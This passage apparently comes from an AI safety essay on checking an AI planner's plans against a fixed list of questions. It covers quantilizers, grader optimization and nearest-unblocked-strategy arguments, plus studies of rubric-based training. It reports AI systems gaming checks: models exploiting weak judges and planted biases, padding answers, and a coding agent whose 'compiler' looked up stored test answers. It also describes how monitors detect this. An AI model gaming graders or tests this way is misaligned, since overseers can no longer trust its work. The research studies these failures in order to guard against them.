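If expected utility follows a bell curve over the base distribution, stricter selection brings smaller and smaller gains. A random choice from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Each of these two steps also multiplies the bound on hidden harm by ten.

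The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If 1% of the actions in it are disastrous, then for *q* = 0.01 the bound on the chance of disaster is 100%, and this bound is reached if the disastrous actions are exactly the ones with the highest expected utility. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) states the assumption that makes human behaviour a reasonable base: people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. An overseer therefore needs the harms missing from the list to be rare in ordinary human plans. That seems likely for a hidden takeover of the building, but less likely for ordinary side effects such as overloading the local grid, which people may often cause without thinking to ask about them.

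A planner that accepts any plan above some standard might also hand the decision to something more dangerous by building a second system that maximizes the score, since that would be an effective way to meet the standard. In a summary of quantilizers, MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to such a system is very unlikely under the base distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the bound quickly because the increases in probability multiply. If a plan has ten steps and the planner picks each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the idea, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

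### As an objective or as a final filter

The planner can use the list as an objective and keep whichever plan gets the best answers, or the overseer can use it as a final filter on the one plan the planner has picked for its task.

Suppose 1% of the plans a planner picks for its task are harmful, and the list catches 90% of those while passing every harmless plan. (These rates are also invented.) Used as a final filter, the list reduces the share of harmful plans from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

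Suppose the planner can now test plans against the list while it searches. It finds a harmful plan that suits its task especially well, but the list rejects it. The planner then tries 100 variations, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is over 99.99%, even though the questions and answers have not changed and the list still rejects nine in ten harmful plans on average.

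A final filter does nothing to make the planner look for safe plans, and a planner that ignores the list may produce plans that nearly always fail it. In the first example, 999 in 1,000 random plans were useless to the overseer. People will be tempted to tell the planner the criteria because this would save a great deal of wasted work.

### Turner's argument against optimizing evaluations

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building an AI that searches for highly rated plans. He divides such a system into an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which evaluates them. He objects to *grader optimization*, where the actor's main or only aim is to increase the grader's output. If designers want diamonds and train the actor to seek plans that the grader predicts will produce many of them, the resulting actor aims for high ratings. A plan rated highly by mistake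 serves that aim as well as one that would produce real diamonds.

Turner illustrates this with two versions of a schoolboy. In the first, his mother makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. In the second, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. The two act alike at first, but the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and, without realizing it, rates plans more highly if they involve him. The first boy learns this and spends less time working and more time near the gym. With enough intelligence, he might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second boy can also misjudge plans, but he has no reason to look for ones he would misjudge.

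Turner thinks the actor will exploit its grader even when the goal is as simple as planting flowers or petting dogs, which suggests to him that the problem is the design, not the complexity of human values. He does not expect a better grader to fix this. He estimated about a 95% chance that people will fail to train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He wants to abandon several schemes, including asking whether a direct translator, the honest reporter in the SmartVault example, says that the diamond is in the room.

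He is also sceptical of limited search. A plan picked at random from those above a high threshold might still involve building a dangerous AI, and a quantilizer still needs someone to supply a suitable base distribution and cut-off. He accepts that a grader is safe if it approves only a few plans that people wrote out in advance, but a planner restricted to those plans can't find anything its designers couldn't have specified themselves. He doesn't object to considering a handful of plans and picking the one that sounds best, as people do every day. He cares whether high ratings are the goal of the search or a means to something else.

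Part of this argument doesn't apply if the reporter is honest, because the answers then contain no mistaken judgements like the mother's for the planner to exploit. Turner's argument still applies to the choice of questions.

Critics questioned whether people could do without such searches. One replied that searching for high-scoring plans may be an effective way to build capable AI. Unless planning isn't useful, or everyone can be persuaded not to use it, researchers will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he objected only to certain designs, including those that optimize a grader's output, and not to planning in general.

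Another critic thought Turner had compared a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. If training gives the second boy slightly wrong values, the critic argued, he will pursue them with all his intelligence, and the result may be just as bad. The critic wanted to compare the errors people are likely to make under each approach, and thought grader optimization might still be the better choice. Turner maintained that the two kinds of error behave differently, because an agent that cares about diamonds would want to avoid being fooled about diamonds. After a long exchange, the two mostly disagreed about how much effort each approach would take.

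The critic's comparison seems fair, since nobody has a reliable way to give an AI chosen values either. An overseer who could be sure of the planner's values would have much less need to question its plans. The lack of that certainty is a reason to keep the list as a check, but not to make it the planner's goal.

In a further reply, a commenter accepted Turner's examples but wrote that his points are not incompatible with graders in general, "just incompatible with 'simple static graders'". Those points would still apply to a fixed list of questions, which is a simple static grader.

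## Could a long enough list of questions close the gaps?

Adding questions to the list lowers the risk of a harmful choice, but a longer search can raise it again. In the previous section's example, one plan in a billion was harmful, passed the list and outscored every acceptable plan. Suppose that new questions catch 99% of those plans, leaving one in 100 billion. A search of a billion plans then ends in a harmful choice about 1% of the time instead of 63%, but a search of 100 billion plans brings the risk back to 63%. Only a complete list would keep the risk from growing with the length of the search. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could write a complete list and how much it would have to contain.

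### The wish for a rescue

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues that adding conditions does not work. In his story, a woman is trapped in a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in to fetch her. The child owns an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the child makes a reset less likely the farther the mother gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, away from the building's centre.

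If the child rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. More conditions could rule out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker who carries out the body after the fire. Each condition removes only one bad way of getting her out. Yudkowsky points out that people don't have a stored rule against blowing up a building with their mother inside. They reject the plan because they foresee that she would die. To replace this judgement with a list of forbidden events, someone would have to judge every possible course of events in advance, and there are far too many.

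An overseer with an honest reporter is better off than the owner of the pump, because the overseer can ask about the consequence itself. Asking whether the mother will be alive and unhurt rules out the explosion, the fall and every other fatal route, including those nobody has imagined. But, as with the fusion generator, the overseer still has to know what to ask. The mother might survive with lasting trauma, or end up on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. The family dog might die while fetching help, which is acceptable but worse than if it had lived. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description of morality exists, but thinks it is long and that nobody can tell beforehand which parts a given plan will put at risk.

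In May 2024 he added a note because people were citing the story as a claim that a superintelligent AI could not understand human values. He meant that a great deal has to go into such a system's *goals*. An honest reporter therefore doesn't answer his argument, because it gives the overseer access to the planner's knowledge without giving the planner any values.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

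A related argument is that when someone blocks a search's top-ranked plan, the search may settle on a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for giving heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it starts planning to invent a new drug.

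Eventually the programmers define a category that covers any case of the AI forcing mind-altering drugs on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. Once the programmers block all of these plans, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. Later it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

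Let *U*ᵢ be the AI's utility function in round *i*, and *X*ᵢ the plan that is best according to *U*ᵢ. If *X*ᵢ is bad, the programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which gives *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ. The new best plan looks fine until the AI can consider more plans. Then it settles on *X*ᵢ₊₁, which resembles *X*ᵢ but differs just enough to escape the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the two plans are similar because the banned behaviour probably scored highly, and a small variation on it will often keep whatever made it score well.

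According to Arbital, this pattern should appear when a system searches for anything that meets a criterion, the domain is too complicated for people to check every near neighbour of a blocked plan, and they can't state exactly what they value there. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches. People often follow the same pattern. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses that expect no penalty for violating its spirit tend to adopt the closest legal alternative.

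One commenter on the entry took this more as a proof that nobody should build such systems than as a warning. He argued that a design that maximizes something and then excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties is obviously doomed, and that reasonable people will work on other designs. The reply was that advanced systems will probably maximize something over a complicated domain anyway. The commenter's point is hardly reassuring for an overseer, because a planner that looks for the best way to do its task, subject to passing a fixed list of questions, has very nearly the form he considered doomed.

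The quiet period before the AI thinks of altering brains also shows a limit of testing. A list can look complete because the current planner can't find the plans that would get past it, and then fail with a more capable planner.

### Why harms are harder to list than aims

People usually know what a plan is for, and can write down the features they want. "The diamond stays on the pedestal" is a claim about one object, and one answer settles it. "Nothing else goes wrong" is a claim about everything the plan affects, so it takes a question for every kind of thing that could go wrong. People also have to find those kinds by imagination, which tends to skip whatever they would never do themselves. Yudkowsky notes that getting someone out of a building sounds like a safe request because it wouldn't occur to a human rescuer to blow the building up. (Researchers have measured a related imbalance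 between criteria for presence and criteria for absence, which the next section describes.)

The list can be shorter than the number of harmful plans suggests, because one human concept can cover many harms. The word "poisonous" applies to an extremely irregular set of molecules, as Arbital points out. An honest reporter could apply it even to a molecule that no chemist has ever seen, so one question would cover an enormous number of substances. The length of the list therefore depends on how many concepts it takes to cover the harms, and people can't add a question about a harm they have no concept for.

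An overseer could instead ask a single catch-all question, such as whether people would object to the plan if they fully understood it. But the answer would then have to contain the whole judgement of what people value.

### The case for narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues hope that narrow questions will be enough for safety, and they suggest that honest answers to even the narrowest ones may define an acceptable utility function for a very general and powerful AI. They argue that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, those people can decide later what a good future would be. For now, an overseer only has to recognize that people are safe, which is clear in a world that is going well. Once it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the overseer can reject the plan without settling the unclear case.

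This still seems to need a long list, because there are many ways for people to look safe when they aren't. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people it shows might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Christiano and colleagues avoid listing these possibilities by asking *why* things look normal. The ordinary explanation is that people are living their lives and the cameras are working. They want the reporter to distinguish this explanation from every alternative, even if it cannot describe the alternative in terms people would understand.

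In one example, someone secretly replaces a chair at 7:05 with another chosen to look identical. The overseer asks why the chair looks the same as it did a minute ago. An honest reporter cannot answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it, even if the replacement used principles that no human understands.

The overseer can describe one way for things to go right and reject everything else, which is far easier than listing the ways for them to go wrong. This works best against deception. A fake scene could look like almost anything, so it looks normal only because someone made it look normal, and that explanation differs from the ordinary one. In the SmartVault example, the blackout involved no faking. The diamond looked safe because it was safe, so asking why it looked safe would produce the ordinary explanation, and the plan would still pass.

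### Leaving the judgement to later people

To get from safe people to a utility function, Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of delegation. They call it a rough proposal that is meant to show why narrow questions may be enough. In a simplified world without chance, it works like this:

1. A person judges only a short stretch of the future, such as the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. The person asks what would happen to them in each case, and might learn that they would eat properly in one and miss a meal in the other.
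2. From all the possible futures the AI is considering, the person picks whoever they would most trust to decide next. This is usually a version of themselves from the near future.
3. That successor picks another successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The successors don't exist yet, so the AI predicts what each would choose.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last successor would like best.

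Nobody in the present has to evaluate the distant future, because the early judges evaluate a day at a time and the later ones have had time to learn what they need for harder judgements. The judges could also have help, such as two AI systems that debate which future person deserves more trust.

The proposal rests on four assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open for them.
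- People are content for AI systems to provide the basics, by present moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait for later people to work out what is good. Providing the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

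The AI mainly has to predict that people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, which does not require predicting their future opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues think any AI able to compete for power could make that prediction.

It is more doubtful that "safe" covers enough. The resource-competition theorem described earlier implies that a planner optimizing hard for what the questions cover can drive everything else to its minimum. People can later restore some of what the planner used up, but they cannot bring back an extinct species or patients who died in a blackout. The questions therefore have to cover every serious loss that people could not later repair. This requires less than a complete morality, but deciding which losses are serious still takes moral judgement.

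The chain could also go wrong on its own. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step might add up, and regard this as a risk people already run, since their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. As an invented example, suppose each daily handover has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong. The chance that the chain has failed is then about 10% after 30 years and 67% after 300.

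Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing along the way looks wrong, and narrow questions would not expose the plan, because an overseer could not use them to tell a clever scheme that people can't understand from random noise.

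The proposed remedy is to compare the many advertisements that the viewer might have seen and would have thought equally harmless. In almost all of those cases, the viewer ends up thinking a world full of paperclips is bad, so the AI should discount the one case in which they don't. This comparison can fail when the healthy outcome is the unusual one. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, for example, an average over possible atmospheres would favour madness. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI make an exception for conditions close to those humans are adapted to. They call the remedy their best guess and are unsure whether an AI could answer the questions it requires about alternative histories.

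An AI might also find it easier to make future people undemanding than to serve them well. The proposal therefore separates the person who judges a possible future from the people who live in it, so that changing the inhabitants doesn't improve the verdict. The Outcome Pump story shows why such a safeguard is necessary. The pump has a Regret Button and makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. An overseer who relies on later judges has to ask whether those judges will be alive and free to object, because a lack of objections doesn't show that they approve.

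*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises another difficulty. A reporter may need to understand human values to answer the harder questions, but its training data deliberately consists of objective questions, so it is unclear where it would have learned those values. It might not need this understanding as long as the questions have clear answers. But a planner can steer the world towards unclear cases, and the overseer then depends on the reporter to recognize them as unclear instead of giving whichever answer seems closest.

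Even if all of this works, it does not justify a fixed list. "Narrow" limits the kind of question, not the number, and the people in the chain choose their questions to suit the futures they are considering. The argument also leaves much of Yudkowsky's point intact, because the decision still relies on human morality through the people who make the later judgements. The questions have to protect those people, which is less demanding than replacing them.

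### When a list can be complete

A fixed list of questions is complete if every harmful plan would get at least one answer that the overseer rejects. Knowing that a list is complete requires an argument that covers all possible plans, including those nobody has thought of. This is easy in tic-tac-toe because there are only 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with crosses, noughts and blanks, so a computer can check them all.

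The reference entry *rich domain* defines the opposite case. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and their knowledge of how it works doesn't put firm limits on what can happen. The entry's examples range from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game to the real world, and it ranks tic-tac-toe played in the real world as richer than the logical game of Go. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* explains the difference with chess. A player at a real board can bribe or drug the opponent, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras. A list of questions that covered every legal move would miss all of these.

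So it matters how many ways a plan can affect things people care about. If the plan is a program that sorts a list of names, the overseer can ask whether the output is in order and whether it contains every name exactly as often as the input did. An empty list would pass the first question, but no wrong output can pass both, however hard the planner searched, because together they define sorting. The program could still do harm by deleting files, sending the names to a stranger or running forever. Running it with a time limit on an isolated machine that has no network connection and stores nothing else prevents these harms, as long as the isolation holds.

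If total harm is at most the sum of the harm through each of *m* channels, and the questions cap the harm through each channel at *ε*, a plan that passes can do at most *mε* of harm. A single channel without a cap removes that guarantee, no matter how strict the other caps are.

A list also has a better chance if harms leave several independent traces. A polluted river shows up in water chemistry, dead fish and sick swimmers, and a question about any of these would expose it. Suppose each trace has an independent 50% chance of being covered by the overseer's list. A harm that leaves five traces goes undetected about 3% of the time, while a harm that leaves one goes undetected half the time. If the two kinds start out equally common, about 94% of the harmful plans that pass will have single-trace harms. A search among passing plans will therefore mostly encounter harms that are hard to notice,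 even if it isn't designed to favor them.

Limits on side effects can protect people whom the overseer has forgotten. Asking "Will the building draw more current than it does now?" would have prevented the blackout even if no question mentioned the clinic. Similar limits on money, land or time guard against many harms, because many harmful plans need a lot of at least one of these. They do little against harms that need almost none of these, such as leaking a password. Arbital favours a stricter approach, in which the AI may use only kinds of plan that people have actively approved. That closes far more gaps than a list of prohibitions, but it also rules out good ideas that nobody had thought of, as does approving only plans that people wrote out in advance.

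An economic policy is the opposite extreme from the sorting program. Suppose a government asks a planner for a way to lower food prices, and its questions are whether prices will fall, whether shops will stay stocked and whether the budget will balance. A policy could pass by draining the country's groundwater, bankrupting small farms or making the country dependent on one foreign supplier. Economic policies work by changing what millions of people do, and each person's reaction may affect something else. The government can't limit side effects very tightly either, since the policy is supposed to change the whole economy.

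Trying the policy in one district for a year, with caps on groundwater use and farm closures, could make the problem smaller. Three questions and two caps are much more likely to be enough for that trial than for the national policy. But the trial can't show whether the national policy might change the price of imported grain, because one district is too small to affect it.

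## What happened when AI models were trained against fixed lists of criteria?

*Reinforcement learning from rubrics*, a way of training language models, is the closest measured analogue of a planner searching against a fixed list of questions. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a judge, often another language model, uses to grade an output. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, the judge marks which criteria each answer meets, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of prompts, this becomes a search for ways of answering that score well.

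Training a model against a fixed list of criteria differs from vetting a plan in two ways. The model produces answers to questions rather than plans that someone will carry out, and the judge scoring those answers makes mistakes, whereas an honest reporter doesn't. The model can therefore gain points from the judge's mistakes as well as from gaps in what the criteria cover. An experiment is informative about vetting plans only if it separates these two effects.

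Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to school assessment and explain why they spread to training. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can check whether medical advice is good. A rubric divides that judgement into smaller ones that a language model can make. The usual reward, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define it, is a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps it between 0 and 1:

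*R* = (*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about anaemia gives 5 points for listing at least three symptoms, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor and 2 for containing no false statements. A long answer that lists the symptoms and gives the advice but includes a false statement scores 0.8. A short, accurate answer with two symptoms and no advice scores 0.2. An overseer using the pass rule would reject both, because failing one criterion is enough for rejection. A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing some criteria by meeting others.

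Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. Later sections discuss two responses: dropping criteria at random, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), and rewriting the rubric during training.

Researchers detect exploitation by comparing a *proxy score*, which training optimizes, with a *reference score*, which rates the same outputs, is more trusted, and is not used in training. The familiar pattern of divergence between the two comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the finding that, as the trained model moves away from the original, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declines.

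### Training with a weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available language model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, which stayed the same for every answer. The model never saw the rubrics, so it could learn which habits raised its scores only from the scores themselves.

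In each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the reference score. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

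Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

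These are answer errors rather than coverage gaps. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean the model got worse at two thirds of its task. A rising share could also be partly due to a shortage of genuine improvements left to make. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. The model had improved, but by much less than the weak judge's scores suggested.

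The pattern was similar on HealthBench, an outside test that grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two examples where the criterion demanded three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unsupported. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in almost the same proportions. Training didn't change the proportions much either, so the model seems to have found more weaknesses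 of the same kinds.

### When the rubric itself was the problem

A stronger judge did not solve every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the untrained medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when grading without it. The training judge's mistakes can't explain this disagreement, because the panel did the grading both times.

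Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for what they included. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other undesirable content. This matches the imbalance between listing aims and listing harms described in the previous section.

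During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers had one of the largest gains, from 26% to 60%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. This suggests that the model made more false claims mostly because it made more claims overall.

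Each prompt had a different rubric, and the comparison used prompts outside the training set, so the model had evidently learned something that worked across many rubrics. If most rubrics favour adding material, changing the rubric from prompt to prompt doesn't remove the reward for padding.

Some of this loss is not strictly a coverage gap, because some rubrics did include a criterion against false statements. A model could fail that criterion and gain more points on others, as in the anaemia example. An overseer using the pass rule could reject such an answer.

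The 78.4% figure also depends on how Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the graders. Graders without the rubric still had to score five qualities, including conciseness, and count false claims. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Graders with a different idea of quality might have rated the trained model more favorably. Still, the ratings for completeness and correctness moved in opposite directions, which a general dislike of long answers would not explain.

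The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench's prompts. Where a majority of the panel named a winner both with and without the rubric, the trained model won on about 68% of prompts with the rubric, and the untrained model won on about 57% without it. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the prompts and the grading rubrics. Training a model on balanced rubrics would be a better test.

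Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational and doesn't establish why quality fell. They ran each training configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Their reference judges are also models, which may miss the same problems as the training judges. On a separate set of answers, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders tend to agree with each other (F1 scores of about 80 out of 100), but that check covered individual criteria, not overall verdicts made without a rubric.

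They also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. It measures how much less likely the model would be to write its rubric-guided answers if it couldn't see the rubric. As this difference shrinks, the model is learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. The measure closely tracked the panel's rubric score and, with the weak judge, showed roughly when to stop training. But it can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it only tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even in medicine, where the panel came to prefer the untrained model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

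### Judges with a planted bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced a known error into the grading, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the judge's errors from the panel's verdicts. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a feature unrelated to its quality. The feature was a certain word or phrase, a fixed structure, a warm closing remark or a statement praising the answer.

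The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Each training run used one scoring bias, which gave a bonus for a particular feature. In six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Nobody had told the model about the bonus, but it occasionally produced the feature by chance, and training reinforced it.

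How soon this happened varied widely. The model began to exploit the warm closing remark after 68 steps on the health questions, and self-praise after 478 on the instructions. Wang and colleagues compared these times with how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if it was more strongly associated with good answers. They attribute this to training reinforcing a harmless-looking habit along with the good work it accompanies. With only three cases per dataset, the pattern is suggestive at best.

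In the other two combinations, the model had not exploited the bias by the end of training. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced the feature too rarely in those settings and might have needed many more steps to find the bias. A short search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a longer one would also find nothing, as with rare harmful plans.

The damage also varied by bias. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. With the planted word and the warm closing, it lost most of that gain, scoring 44.4 and 43.2. With self-praise, it fell to 36.1, below its score before training. On an instruction-following test, all three exploited biases left the model worse than before training.

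Wang and colleagues mainly studied one small model, and the "clean" score came from another language model that has its own biases. Their experiment concerns answer errors, since the second judge rewarded something worthless. It does show that a search can find a flaw in the scoring even when it has no information about the flaw and isn't designed to exploit it.

The flaw was easier to spot by comparing outputs over time than by examining a single answer. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs, and it detected the exploitation in all six runs, on average within about 20 steps of its start. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six. An overseer who sees only a finished plan has no earlier versions to compare it with.

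### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

Software tests come closer to being a fully accurate source of answers. A test runs a program and records what it did, so the result is true unless the test itself is faulty. If a program passes every test and still doesn't work, the tests didn't check for the problem.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each task had a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agents, combined those features as a real user might, but covered only what the specification required. The agents wrote a program, ran the visible tests and revised it. An outer search chose which versions to develop or keep, but no model was trained.

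The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group the rows of a joined table because the agent had written the two features separately.

The clearest example of selection came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same search was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it had the higher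 visible score.

The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for larger tasks. In the worst tenth of cases, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps, which complicates the claim that the problem grows with capability. But even the best models had some gap, and longer searches did not reliably close it. In an earlier study of code for graphics processors, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, the difference between apparent and real success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

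Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. For the database, this cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. They suggest that more tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the signal, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

One case in *SpecBench* closely matches the imbalance in the medical rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the whole suite and 83% of the hidden tests from *SpecBench*. Almost all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite had checked that correct programs run correctly, but not that incorrect programs produce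 an error.

Zhao and colleagues call every gap between the two scores "reward hacking", which is too broad if the term implies cheating. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without exploiting anything. But for someone deciding whether to use the program, it matters more that the visible tests were misleading.

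Hidden tests may also be less necessary for catching obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let coding agents work in a setting where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the tests. A language model that judged the results was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Lookup tables are easy to catch because anyone who reads the code can recognize them. The C compiler is harder to catch because nothing in it looks like cheating, and a reviewer would have to think of invalid programs before noticing that it accepts them.

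### What carries over to plans

An honest reporter would remove the answer errors, so the rise from 39% to 65% doesn't show how often a bad plan would pass if the answers were truthful. The experiments with the strong judge and with software tests are more relevant. In both, better answers to the listed questions left a problem that the list did not cover, and the C compiler shows that this can happen even when every answer is true and nobody is trying to cheat.

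The sizes of these effects don't carry over to overseeing plans. The trained medical model gave wordier and less accurate answers on many prompts, and three other models could detect the decline by reading those answers. An overseer of plans may worry more about a single harm that is rare, severe and hard to notice. None of these experiments measured how often a search finds a plan with such a harm.

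An honest reporter could also cover more cases than a software test, which checks only the input its author chose. An overseer could ask the reporter whether the compiler will accept *any* invalid program, and the truthful answer would apply to all of them.

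## Do random or follow-up questions help within a single review?

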